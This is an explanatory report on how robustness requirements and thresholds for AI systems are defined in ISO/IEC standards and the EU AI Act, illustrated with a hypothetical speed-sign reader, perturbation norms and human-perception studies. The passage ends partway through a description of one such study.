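# Robustness thresholds and robustness-improvement guidance for AI systems: what standards have not yet defined

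## What a robustness requirement consists of

Robustness is an AI system's ability to maintain its performance when its inputs or operating conditions change. AI systems often do well on test data but worse in use. During development, one model diagnosed diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists, but in a field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) lists this case with two others: a pneumonia model that relied on irrelevant marks, such as hooks at the edges of X-ray images, and a coloured patch that disabled part of a self-driving car's vision.

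The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as medical devices or credit-scoring software, to achieve an "appropriate level" of robustness, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The article gives no figure. Lawmakers left the detail to technical standards, and anyone writing a threshold into a standard must first decide what it measures.

### Why nobody can test for “any circumstances”

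The usual starting point is a definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write AI standards jointly. Their report on neural networks, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), defines robustness as an AI system's ability to “maintain its level of performance under any circumstances”. Performance here means how well the system does its task, not how fast it runs.

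No system meets this definition if it is taken literally. A car's camera system for reading speed-limit signs would have to read them through fog so thick that no light from the sign reaches the lens. It would also have to read them with the camera unplugged, since a note to the definition says it is deliberately broad so as not to exclude hardware failure. A 2010 definition from ISO, IEC and the engineering body IEEE requires less. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, an entry in a systems-engineering reference work, gives it as the degree to which a system functions correctly despite “invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions”.

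A robustness requirement cannot sensibly demand that a system's output stay the same under every possible change to its input, and better cameras would not solve this problem. Freiesleben and Grote point out that if no change in one thing can affect another, the first is not a cause of the second. A sign-reading system whose answer stayed the same however the picture changed would be ignoring the picture.

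Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves a similar result for a much weaker requirement. For every realistic picture, the system must give the same answer to any other picture that differs from it by less than a fixed margin. Dirt, fading and odd light could turn a photograph of a 30 sign into a photograph of an 80 sign through a series of changes, each smaller than the margin. No change may alter the answer, so a system that reads the first sign as 30 must also read the last as 30. If such a chain of realistic pictures joins any two signs, which one may doubt, only a system that gives the same answer to every picture can meet the requirement. Hornischer's main theorem does not need this assumption but needs others. He considers letting the margin vary from picture to picture, which he finds too weak, and stating the requirement as a probability, which he thinks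 is a promising start.

A robustness requirement that a useful system can pass must exclude some pictures or some disturbances, or allow some errors.

### The parts of a requirement

Freiesleben and Grote treat robustness as a relation between a *target*, which should stay stable, and a *modifier*, which changes. The *domain* is the range of changes to the modifier, and the *tolerance* is how far the target may move. The target is robust if no change within the domain moves it by more than the tolerance. For a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays, the target might be its diagnostic performance and the modifier the make of X-ray machine. The acceptable tolerance depends on the use, and Freiesleben and Grote would allow far less for a system that supports clinical decisions than for one that filters out emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

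One word in the scheme invites confusion. Standards writers use “domain” for the range of inputs a system is meant to handle, and not for the range of disturbances. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) illustrates it with a face-capture system whose domain might include only faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70% of the face visible. A testable requirement needs both ranges. The one for disturbances is the *perturbation set*: all the perturbations, or specified changes to the input or operating conditions, that the system must withstand, with their sizes. The one for inputs is the *domain of use*. For the sign reader, a requirement might look like this (the values are invented):

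| Part | What it settles | Sign reader |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What must stay stable | The share of signs read correctly |
| Perturbation set | Which changes, and how large | Rain up to a stated rate, low sun at stated angles, stickers covering up to a stated share of the sign |
| Domain of use | Where the system is meant to work | Speed-limit signs on German roads, above a minimum size in the picture |
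| Tolerance | How much error is acceptable | At most 6% of signs misread |

The target is harder to set than it looks. Misreading a 30 speed-limit sign as 80 could kill someone, while the reverse mostly annoys the drivers behind, but a plain count of errors treats the two alike. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) gives two contrasting examples. A video filter for children should let nothing harmful through, even if it blocks some innocent films, whereas a shop may accept false alarms if its detector catches most thieves. The provider has to decide which errors matter before asking whether they stay rare.

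The requirement also needs to state the right answer for a perturbed input. If a sticker completely hides the digits, for example, the requirement needs to either exclude such stickers from the perturbation set or count "no reading" as correct.

### The requirement as a formula

Put together, the parts give one inequality:

**mean over (x, y) in D of [ max over p in S of ℓ(f(p(x)), y) ] ≤ τ**

Here x is a picture from the domain of use D, and y is the speed shown on the sign. S is the set of perturbations, p is one of them, and p(x) is the picture after p has been applied, for example by adding rain. The system f turns that picture into a reading. The loss ℓ is 1 if the reading is wrong and 0 if it is right. A picture counts as failed if any perturbation in the set produces a misreading. The share of failed pictures must not exceed τ, the *robustness threshold*, which is 6% in the table.

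Freiesleben and Grote's own formula limits the distance between the target before the change and the target after it, whereas the formula above compares each reading with the truth. If the target is the system's individual answers, a sign reader that misreads a certain 30 sign as an 80 in both sunshine and rain counts as perfectly stable. Stability tests take less work because the tester does not need to know the true speed limit, but they show only whether the answer changes.

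The “max” makes this a worst-case measure, the usual form in research on deliberate attacks. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021), a learning theory paper, for instance, models adversarial robustness by replacing the ordinary error with the largest error over a pre-defined set of perturbations. Replacing “max” with “mean” gives an average-case measure, which can change whether a system passes. In an invented example, a tester makes three altered copies of each of 1,000 pictures, one with rain, one with glare and one with a sticker. The system misreads 20 of the copies with rain, 30 of those with glare and 50 of those with stickers.

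- Averaged over all 3,000 altered pictures, the error rate is 3.3%.
- Under the single worst condition, stickers, it is 5%.
- Picture by picture, as in the formula, it lies somewhere between 5% and 10%. It is 5% if rain and glare defeat the system only on pictures where the sticker does too, and 10% if the three kinds of failure never fall on the same picture.

With a limit of 6%, the system passes on the first two counts and may fail on the third, so a standard that specified only the limit would settle little.

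Many test reports instead give a *performance drop*, which is performance in normal conditions minus performance under perturbation. If the system reads 99% of the unaltered pictures correctly and 95% of those with stickers, the drop is four percentage points. A small drop is good only if the system performed well in normal conditions. A system that reads 70% of signs correctly on a clear day and 69% in the rain drops by only one point, but it is unsafe for driving in either condition. Tamponi and colleagues therefore assume a trained and tested system, with known performance in standard conditions, before any robustness test begins.

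### Accident and attack, inside and outside the domain

Rain and glare are natural perturbations, and so is a sticker that a football fan puts on a road sign without meaning to mislead the system. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually slightly, to make the system err. In the best-known case, which Hornischer cites, a small sticker on a stop sign led AI models to classify the sign as a speed-limit sign.

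Whether a perturbation is natural or deliberate affects the choice between an average and a worst-case measure. To compute an average, the tester has to decide how often each perturbation occurs, and for rain the weather records help. Attackers look for the one sticker that works, so an average over random stickers is little guide to how a system will handle an attack. For this reason, Davenport (2025), in *Symbolic Computation, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*, doubts that statistical tests will catch security problems. Davenport, who convenes one of the European working groups on AI standards, describes the distinction as one between what can go wrong and what someone can make go wrong. A worst-case measure also makes sense for natural perturbations such as heavy rain, however, if a single misreading could be fatal.

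Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies that show how much the resulting tests can differ. Both concern neural networks that look for disease in medical images. The kidney cancer researchers subjected theirs to six kinds of adversarial attack. The tuberculosis researchers trained theirs on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both groups compared the same measure of performance before and after the attacks or the change of data, but a buyer could infer almost nothing about performance on one test from a good result on the other.

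The distinction between accident and attack is also a legal one in the AI Act. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the Act's robustness clause as covering only unintentional causes and its cybersecurity clause as covering deliberate attacks. They call the division artificial because the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act covers both. ISO/IEC's definition of robustness is also broad enough to cover both, and the broad sense is more useful for designing tests because the fan's sticker and the attacker's can be on the same part of the same sign.

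ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft on statistical testing, makes a separate distinction between *in-domain* and *out-of-domain* robustness, based on whether a perturbation takes the system outside the domain it was built for. Its example is a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany. Background noise and a cheap microphone are hard conditions inside the domain, while Austrian German is outside it. A change in the mix of speakers is also outside the domain, though less obviously. If the provider assumed equal numbers of men and women but four in five speakers are men, measured performance can shift even though every voice is of a familiar kind. Such changes are *distribution shifts*, differences between the data a system was built on and the data it receives in use.

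For the sign reader, rain on a German road is in-domain and an Austrian sign is out-of-domain. To test out-of-domain robustness, the tester replaces D in the formula with another domain and may well want a different target too. A provider might reasonably promise only that the system will detect the foreign sign and leave the driver to read it, and ISO/IEC accept such handovers as a way of achieving robustness. The provider also decides what counts as in-domain. If the system fails in snow, the provider can exclude snow from the domain of use, and the failure no longer counts against the in-domain result. That is legitimate if drivers know about the exclusion and the car can detect snow. Otherwise, the provider has mostly just documented the problem in the manual.

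### What a standard can oblige anyone to do

Davenport's example of a good requirement is that a seat-belt clip must not open under a specified force in newtons, with the test described alongside the number. British standards writers published a specification for a sound seat belt in 1960, but the law did not require manufacturers to fit belts in the front seats of new cars until 1966. AI standards likewise define requirements, while the law makes them compulsory, so it matters which kind of document a requirement appears in.

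A *technical report* contains definitions, background and descriptions of methods, but no requirements, so a product cannot fail it. The 2021 text with the “any circumstances” definition is a technical report. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have since endorsed it, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). The endorsed text is still a technical report, although Tamponi and colleagues call it a harmonised standard.

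An *international standard* can contain requirements, which its writers mark with the word “shall”. It remains voluntary, and binds a company only if the company claims to conform to it or a customer or government requires it. World Trade Organization rules do give international standards a special status, as ISO/IEC (2026) note in their procedures for technical work.

A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. An annex lists which of its clauses correspond to which parts of the law. A provider that follows those clauses gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities presume that its product meets the corresponding legal requirements. Nolte and colleagues explain that even harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider may show by other means that its sign reader is robust enough, but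 it must then justify its own choice of perturbations, measure and limit.

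## What the present standards require and where they stop

No harmonised standard for AI robustness exists yet. Providers looking for a published text to test against will mostly find the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which covers neural networks. Part 1 is the technical report that contains the "any circumstances" definition. Part 2 is an international standard on mathematical proof. Part 3 is a draft on statistical testing that includes rules for setting a threshold.

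### Proof, and four properties to prove

Part 1 is a survey. Its European catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023), describes its scope as background on existing methods for assessing neural networks.

Part 2 covers formal methods, which ISO (2023) describes in three steps. The tester writes the network as a mathematical function, states the requirement as a formula, and runs a program that tries to prove that the network meets it. In the standard's example, a network has labelled a photograph "car", and the tester wants to know whether altering any one pixel could change the label. The program returns a proof that it could not, a counterexample, or no conclusion. Even if the network is robust, the program may be unable to prove it in a reasonable time, so anyone writing a pass mark has to state whether "no conclusion" counts as a fail.

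Parts 2 and 3 both describe four properties that a tester might check:

- *Stability* is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. The sign reader should still answer 30 when it starts to rain.
- *Sensitivity* is the extent to which the output varies when the input changes. It suits systems that produce a number, such as the distance to a sign, where a little rain should move the estimate only slightly.
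- *Relevance* ranks the inputs by their influence on the output. The digits on the sign should matter more than the tree behind it.
- *Reachability* is about whether an AI agent can end up in a given set of states. For a car that adjusts its speed to the signs it reads, one such state would be driving at 80 in a 30 zone.

Not all of these convert easily into a limit. Sensitivity, for example, does not have a consistent meaning. A note in Part 2 describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative", which looks like a slip for "more likely". The draft of Part 3 (ISO, 2025) instead describes sensitivity as the ability to keep outputs within a certain neighbourhood. High sensitivity therefore means that the output changes a lot in Part 2 and that its changes are well controlled in the draft of Part 3, so a buyer who wrote "high sensitivity"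 into a contract could get either.

To assess relevance, a person looks at one input at a time and judges whether the network relied on sensible features. The draft warns that generalising from such judgements amplifies the reviewer's bias. To assess reachability, the tester samples sequences of events and may miss the dangerous ones, so the draft recommends statistical tests only when the range of possible outputs is small enough and the tester can run enough sequences. Stability is the easiest of the four to quantify, since the tester can count how often the answer changes.

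ISO/IEC 25059 has a wider scope, covering AI systems in general. It is a quality model, a structured list of the characteristics that make an AI system good. It places robustness under reliability and separates it from "functional correctness", its term for how well a system does its task. According to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059 rev*, a provider can compare its own quality requirements with the list to see whether they are complete. A provider that had left out robustness would notice, but would still have to write the requirement itself. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed a revised edition of the standard as under development in July 2026.

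### When the provider sets the limit

The draft of Part 3 dates from December 2025. ELOT, the Greek standards body, took comments on it from 2 February to 27 March 2026 (*ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*, 2026). In June 2026 ISO still listed it as a draft, with voting closed, so the published text may differ from the draft discussed here.

The draft links thresholds to the stages of a system's life cycle. At the start of a project, the provider must specify its robustness objectives and how it will measure them. It should also describe the expected disturbances, including how strong they are and how much they vary. It must then define thresholds and justify them in the documentation.

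A provider that sets no threshold at the start must define one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". This is reasonable for a new kind of system, because nobody may yet know what is achievable, but it also lets the provider fit the limit to the product. Suppose a prototype sign reader loses nine percentage points in heavy rain. A provider with no earlier target could set the limit at ten, write a short justification and pass. This risk is smaller if "baseline" means only performance in normal conditions, because the provider would not yet know the drop, but the draft does not define the word.

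Thresholds continue to apply after the system is first tested. The tester must evaluate each part of the domain against its own threshold, and must justify dividing a large domain into regions, so that the division does not skew the result. For example, averaging results from snow with many more from sunshine would hide a failure in snow. The tester must consider disturbances separately where possible and also test meaningful combinations, such as rain with low sun. Moving the network to a car's own chip often means calculating with fewer digits, so the provider should check afterwards that the system still meets its thresholds. After release, the provider must regularly collect new data and apply the same thresholds, more often for riskier uses. If the network keeps learning, the provider must test each updated version on both the old and the new data.

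These are demanding rules about consistency. A limit of ten points would satisfy them as well as a limit of one.

### Five methods, three of them with a limit

The draft describes five ways of measuring robustness. The simplest is the drop in performance under disturbance. The draft's examples of disturbances include electrical noise on a heart trace, unfamiliar accents and ageing sensors, and the tester can also use adversarial examples. The threshold for the drop "shall be determined ahead of the assessment", based on the task, domain, use case and context, along with existing knowledge and good practice. If the measured drop is lower than the threshold, the system "shall be considered robust" in that respect. The rule sets no condition on performance before the disturbance, so the sign reader that falls from 70% to 69% would pass almost any limit.

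A targeted test is possible when the tester understands a disturbance well enough to produce it on demand. The draft bases this test on CheckList, a method for testing language software that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020. A program swaps neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or adds a random web address to the end of a message, and the tester counts how often the output changes. Here too, the provider must set the threshold beforehand, as a maximum share of failed cases.

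In one CheckList example, the tester adds a cheerful phrase to a text and checks that the system's confidence that the text is positive does not fall by more than a certain amount. The test therefore needs both this allowed drop, which determines whether a single case fails, and a threshold for how many cases may fail. A provider can make the test easier to pass by loosening either one, and a report that gives only the failure rate leaves out the allowed drop.

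Reliability engineering, the third method with a limit, is for rare failures. If one altered picture in a million fools the sign reader, random testing would take millions of pictures to find a handful of failures. The draft points to multi-level splitting, which Webb, Rainforth and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019. In outline, the tester keeps the tenth of the altered pictures that bring the reader closest to a mistake, generates new variants of them, and repeats. Six rounds reach the one-in-a-million cases, since 0.1⁶ = 0.000001. The provider must set a critical probability in advance, and the system passes if its estimated probability of failure is lower. The estimate doesn't prove that the true probability is below the limit, but any failure the search finds is real.

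The same clause of the draft also covers two measures of a model's uncertainty, but the critical probability does not fit them well because neither gives the probability of a failure. Shannon entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its confidence in one answer, even if that answer is wrong. For example, entropy is low when a sign reader classifies a 30 sign with a sticker as an 80 sign with 99% confidence. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input many times with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the answers vary.

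The draft contains no threshold for the last two methods. Separability metrics estimate the smallest change to an input that could alter the output. Suppose the network's score for "30" is 0.6 higher than its score for "80", and changing the picture by one unit can shrink that lead by at most 0.2. Altering the output then takes a change of at least 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 units. The maximum rate at which the scores can change, 0.2 in this example, is difficult to find. The tester measures the rate at many sampled points and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the maximum. If the estimate is too low, the 3-unit figure overstates the network's robustness.

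Curvature analysis assumes that realistic inputs form a fairly simple surface within the space of all possible inputs. The tester measures how strongly the corresponding surface of outputs bends, and a flatter surface suggests a more robust network. A regulator would probably struggle to set a limit on curvature, because a curvature value does not translate into a number of misread signs.

The draft recommends using both to compare models, and "not in isolation as an absolute assessment". The wording is "should" rather than "shall", so this is not a requirement.

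| Method | Figure it produces | Limit in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Performance lost under the disturbance | Provider sets it before the test |
| Targeted test | Share of test cases failed | Provider sets it before the test |
| Reliability engineering | Estimated probability of a failure | Provider sets it before the test |
| Separability | Estimated smallest change that alters the output | None, for comparing models |
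| Curvature | How strongly the output surface bends | None, for comparing models |

The draft's "thresholding process" for each method lists things to consider but gives no steps for getting from the task and context to a figure. Two companies could follow the draft, test identical sign readers, measure the same eight-point drop and reach opposite verdicts because one had chosen a limit of five points and the other a limit of ten. The draft does at least let an auditor check whether a company wrote its limit down before the test and what reasons it gave.

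### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The AI Act approaches the matter from the other end, with a legal duty and no method. Article 15 has five paragraphs:

1. High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle.
2. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, together with bodies such as metrology authorities.
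3. Providers must declare the levels of accuracy and the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use.
4. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system itself or its environment. Redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, is one way to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs become its future inputs.
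5. Systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The attacks listed include tampering with training data and adversarial examples.

Paragraphs 1 and 4 may set different standards. If misreading 6% of signs in the rain is an appropriate level for some use, a system that misreads 5% satisfies paragraph 1. But if a careful engineer could get the figure down to 2%, one could argue that the system is not "as resilient as possible", as paragraph 4 requires. It is easier to set a fixed threshold for paragraph 1 than for paragraph 4, because what is possible changes as the technology improves.

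Paragraph 3 of Article 15 covers only accuracy. Article 13 requires a provider to tell users the level of robustness against which it has tested the system, but Article 15 does not set that level.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, changes where Article 15 applies but not its text. High-risk systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, count as complying with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they meet the conditions in that act. Those requirements, in paragraph 5, cover adversarial examples, so what these systems must do about them may depend largely on how the Cyber Resilience Act treats them. The Commission can also limit how Article 15 applies to products for which sector law already gives equal or better protection.

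Machinery is now among the products to which Article 15 does not apply directly, and the Commission must instead write matching requirements into machinery law. Cars were in that group from the start, so the robustness requirement can apply to the sign reader only through vehicle rules.

### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023. Its replacement request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate items.

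Under the four paragraphs on accuracy, the standards must require providers to choose, declare, measure and validate accuracy metrics and levels, taking the risks into account. Where justified, the standards must also supply tools and metrics for measuring accuracy against "suitably defined levels" specific to certain AI systems. The Commission therefore expected some standards to contain levels for particular uses, or at least to define how to set them.

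The robustness clause in the standardisation request has two sentences. The first calls for specifications on robustness, and the second requires them to cover everything in Article 15(4). That paragraph uses the phrase "as resilient as possible" but does not mention levels. The "appropriate level" of robustness comes from Article 15(1), which is mentioned only in the general part of the request, in the instruction to CEN and CENELEC to keep the three sets of standards coherent. A committee could therefore satisfy a narrow reading of the robustness clause without addressing thresholds.

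The general part is more demanding. Where applicable, every harmonised standard must include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" for compliance. The standards must also cover a range of technical solutions for manufacturers to choose from, possibly with guidance on how to assess and implement them. If the committee follows these requirements, a robustness standard will include criteria an inspector can check and some advice on how to build a robust system. However, the committee could leave out the criteria by deciding that they are not applicable.

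In *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023) compared the standards then under consideration with the AI Act's requirements. They found that the international standards partly covered the requirements, and that CEN and CENELEC already planned European standards for many of the remaining gaps. They also recommended areas that needed more attention. Much therefore depends, for robustness, on the content of the European standards.

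### The European text is now Part 5, and it has barely begun

The text is part of the prEN 18229 series, where "pr" marks a draft. Catalogues from 2026 differ on which part covers robustness because the committee has rearranged the series more than once.

In 2025, Part 2 of EN 18229 covered both accuracy and robustness. The Serbian catalogue entry, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), still lists both topics and records that comments closed on 6 January 2026. By March 2026, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) listed a Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. In July, Portail Qualité described the parts as covering logging, transparency and human oversight, and did not mention accuracy or robustness.

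Accuracy and robustness both returned the following month as new projects. In its catalogue, *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body DIN lists accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5, both with a starting date of 4 August 2026 and no draft. Part 2 is still confusing because in November 2026 DIN still listed it as "Accuracy and robustness", although its summary is entirely about transparency. The project number matches that of DIN's earlier entry, so the subject probably changed while the old title stayed.

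The other parts are well ahead of Part 5. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that CEN members received the draft on logging in May 2026, and according to DIN, the public could comment on the draft on human oversight until 7 October. Part 4, on accuracy, at least has a published scope, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes its requirements and guidance as "not specific to any particular sector". If Part 5 follows the same pattern, it will have to cover both medical devices and credit scoring, which makes a single threshold unlikely.

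The committee has little time. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By then they had published one of the standards, on quality management. The request expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven months after work on Part 5 began, unless the Commission extends or replaces it.

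CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out an exceptional measure to speed up the process. A draft that does well in the public enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. If this applies to Part 5, a company that objects to a threshold, or to the lack of one, may have to wait until the second edition for the committee to address its objection.

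The European Union has postponed the deadlines for providers, citing the delay in standards as one of the reasons. The duties for high-risk systems, including Article 15, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### No figure, little help with improvement, little beyond neural networks

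Article 15, the Commission's request and the draft of Part 3 contain no robustness threshold. People disagree about whether a standard should contain one. But even someone who thinks providers should choose their own limits could want more than the draft offers, such as a worked example or a minimum that providers must meet regardless of their justification for a lower limit.

Improving robustness gets even less attention. If the sign reader fails its test in the rain, the provider can learn from the draft how to measure and document the failure and how often to measure it again. Handovers to a person, which the draft accepts, and the backups and fail-safe plans in Article 15 limit the damage when the model fails, but they do not make the model better at reading signs in the rain. To learn how to do that, the provider has to turn to the research literature.

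All three parts of ISO/IEC 24029 are about neural networks. Some of their methods would transfer easily to other systems. Performance drops and targeted tests need only inputs and outputs, so a tester could already apply them to a decision tree, and the obstacle is mostly the scope clause. Other methods would not transfer, such as dropout, which switches off parts of a network. The slope calculation behind separability also makes little sense for a rule that approves a loan at an income of €30,000 and refuses it at €29,999. The law also covers AI systems other than neural networks, and the European Union's new list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems has a separate entry for symbolic AI and expert systems.

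## Choosing the disturbances and their size

Under the draft of Part 3, the provider describes the expected disturbances and their strength. This description can determine the test result. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) notes that a network trained to read handwritten digits despite brightness changes of up to 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) has very little robustness to changes of 0.4. One tester could report a good score at 0.3 and another a terrible score at 0.4 for the same network.

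The kind of disturbance matters as much as its size. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 publications, points out that evidence of robustness to one type of change does not establish robustness to another. A buyer therefore can't interpret a claim that a sign reader is "95% robust" without knowing the set of disturbances it was tested on.

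### Measuring the size of a disturbance

A digital picture usually stores brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, with three numbers per pixel in a colour picture. The *maximum-change norm*, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any one of these numbers. A common limit is 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) also uses it. Under this limit, an attacker may change a value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108, which is about 3% of the full range in either direction. The attacker may do this to every value in the picture at once. Each value has up to 17 possible settings, so a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with 3,072 values, has up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions. The tester cannot try them all, so has to search for a harmful one.

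Other norms add up the changes or count them, and they can disagree about which of two changes is larger. The table compares two changes to the same small picture, in brightness levels (for the last norm, in values changed):

| Norm | What it measures | Every value moves by 8 | One value moves by 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum change (ℓ∞) | The largest single change | 8 | 255 |
| Euclidean (ℓ2) | The square root of the sum of squared changes | 443 | 255 |
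| Sum (ℓ1) | All the changes added up | 24,576 | 255 |
| Count (ℓ0) | How many values change | 3,072 | 1 |

The change to a single value is much larger than the other change by the first norm, but smaller by the other three. The choice of norm therefore determines which disturbances a test covers. A limit of 8 on the maximum change excludes almost every sticker, because a sticker changes a few pixels a lot. It also excludes moving the whole picture one pixel to the left, which most people would not notice.

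For weather and camera faults, researchers mostly use graded scales instead. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known one. Its test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption, such as fog, frost and motion blur, at five levels of severity. Each level is a setting in an image-processing program, so level 3 fog need not be as hard as level 3 blur. The paper corrects for this by dividing a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. ResNet-50, for example, made 57% as many errors as AlexNet on brightened pictures and 89% as many on pictures blurred as if by frosted glass. This makes scores easier to compare, but it also makes them depend on how well AlexNet happens to handle each type of corruption.

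*SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5, the top of the scale, because perturbations at that level often hide the object that the network is supposed to recognise. Two laboratories can therefore both report results "on ImageNet-C" after testing with different perturbation sets.

Disturbances to text are usually measured in edits. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) tests a network that decides whether two questions mean the same thing, using levels from one to five that give the number of edits, such as a typing error or a synonym. For instructions to a code-writing program, the levels instead set the probability of typing errors, from 5% to 25%. Edits are easy to count, but by count alone a missing comma is as large a disturbance as a missing "not".

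Physical units, such as millimetres of rain per hour, describe conditions outside the test, so a provider can look up how often it rains that hard on German roads and choose the range accordingly. The range depends on the place. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of heavy snow, which may matter less for self-driving cars in the tropics. The drawback of physical units is that the tester must either wait for the weather or simulate it and show that the simulated rain affects the camera as real rain would. The same rainfall also degrades the image more with a bare lens than with a camera behind a wiped windscreen, so the requirement should state where to measure the rain.

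### When a disturbance changes the right answer

None of these units measures whether the right answer is still the same. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of a goldfinch photograph, both at a Euclidean distance of 19 from the original. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise that a person can hardly see. A requirement to withstand all changes up to that size would force the network to label the pineapple a goldfinch, while a limit low enough to exclude the pineapple would also exclude the harmless noise. The maximum-change norm has the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues cite a case in which a change of 16/255 makes a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, although random noise of that size doesn't change what the picture shows.

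A network can thus fail by changing its answer when it should not, or by keeping its answer when it should change. Most robustness tests look only for the first failure. Tramèr and colleagues looked for the second in a digit-reading network. A mathematical proof showed that, for 87% of the test pictures, changing the pixels by up to 0.4 each could not move the network from its original, correct answer. The researchers altered digits within that limit so that people would read them as different digits. A program made 100 of these pictures, one of the researchers made 50 by hand, and 40 people labelled them.

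The network agreed with the people on 63% of the program's pictures and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was valid. It showed that the network's answers would stay the same throughout the perturbation set, but the set contained pictures whose right answer had changed. A network that read the new digits correctly would have done worse on the certificate. On the program's pictures that had changed people's answers at this size, an ordinary network with no defences gave the new answer 51% of the time, while none of the five defended networks did so more than 27% of the time.

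Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect measure of distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If every picture of a 30 sign were closer to all other pictures of 30 signs than to any picture of an 80 sign, a program could read any new sign without error by finding the closest labelled example. A standards committee will not have such a measure, so it has to choose an imperfect one and a limit low enough that the correct answer stays the same for most inputs. Even a low limit has a drawback, because networks trained to withstand changes below 0.1 were already worse than the ordinary network at noticing that a digit had changed.

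These were simple black-and-white digits, and 0.4 is a very large change. Bartoldson and colleagues found the same problem at the usual limit of 8/255, on small colour pictures of animals and vehicles. Their best network classified 94% of the unaltered pictures correctly and 74% after an attack. It got 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked pictures wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can interpret pictures, then tried to classify those 2,629. The team judged 727 of them invalid because too few of the four raters could still match them to their original labels. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network.

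If people classified all the other pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked set would be about 90%. A standard that required 95% at 8/255 would therefore exceed human accuracy, and a network could meet it only by giving answers that no longer fit the pictures. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the same network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. Three raters from one team are too few to settle the human figure, but it is plausible that the attack lowers human accuracy, because people did worse on the attacked pictures than on the originals.

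### Setting the range by what people still recognise

Hu and colleagues base their method on the rule that if a change to a picture does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the machine's either. The perturbation set therefore includes changes only up to the point where people begin to make mistakes.

To find that point, they altered photographs in eight ways, including frost, blur and changes of contrast, and showed them to about 2,000 people online. Each person saw a picture for a fifth of a second and said whether it contained a car. Five people judged each picture, which produced 40,000 answers for altered pictures and as many for originals. The researchers measured each alteration with an image-quality metric that estimates how much visual information is left. On their scale, 0 means no visible loss and 1 means nothing is left. They sorted the pictures by this value and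 looked for the point at which people became significantly less accurate than they were on the originals.

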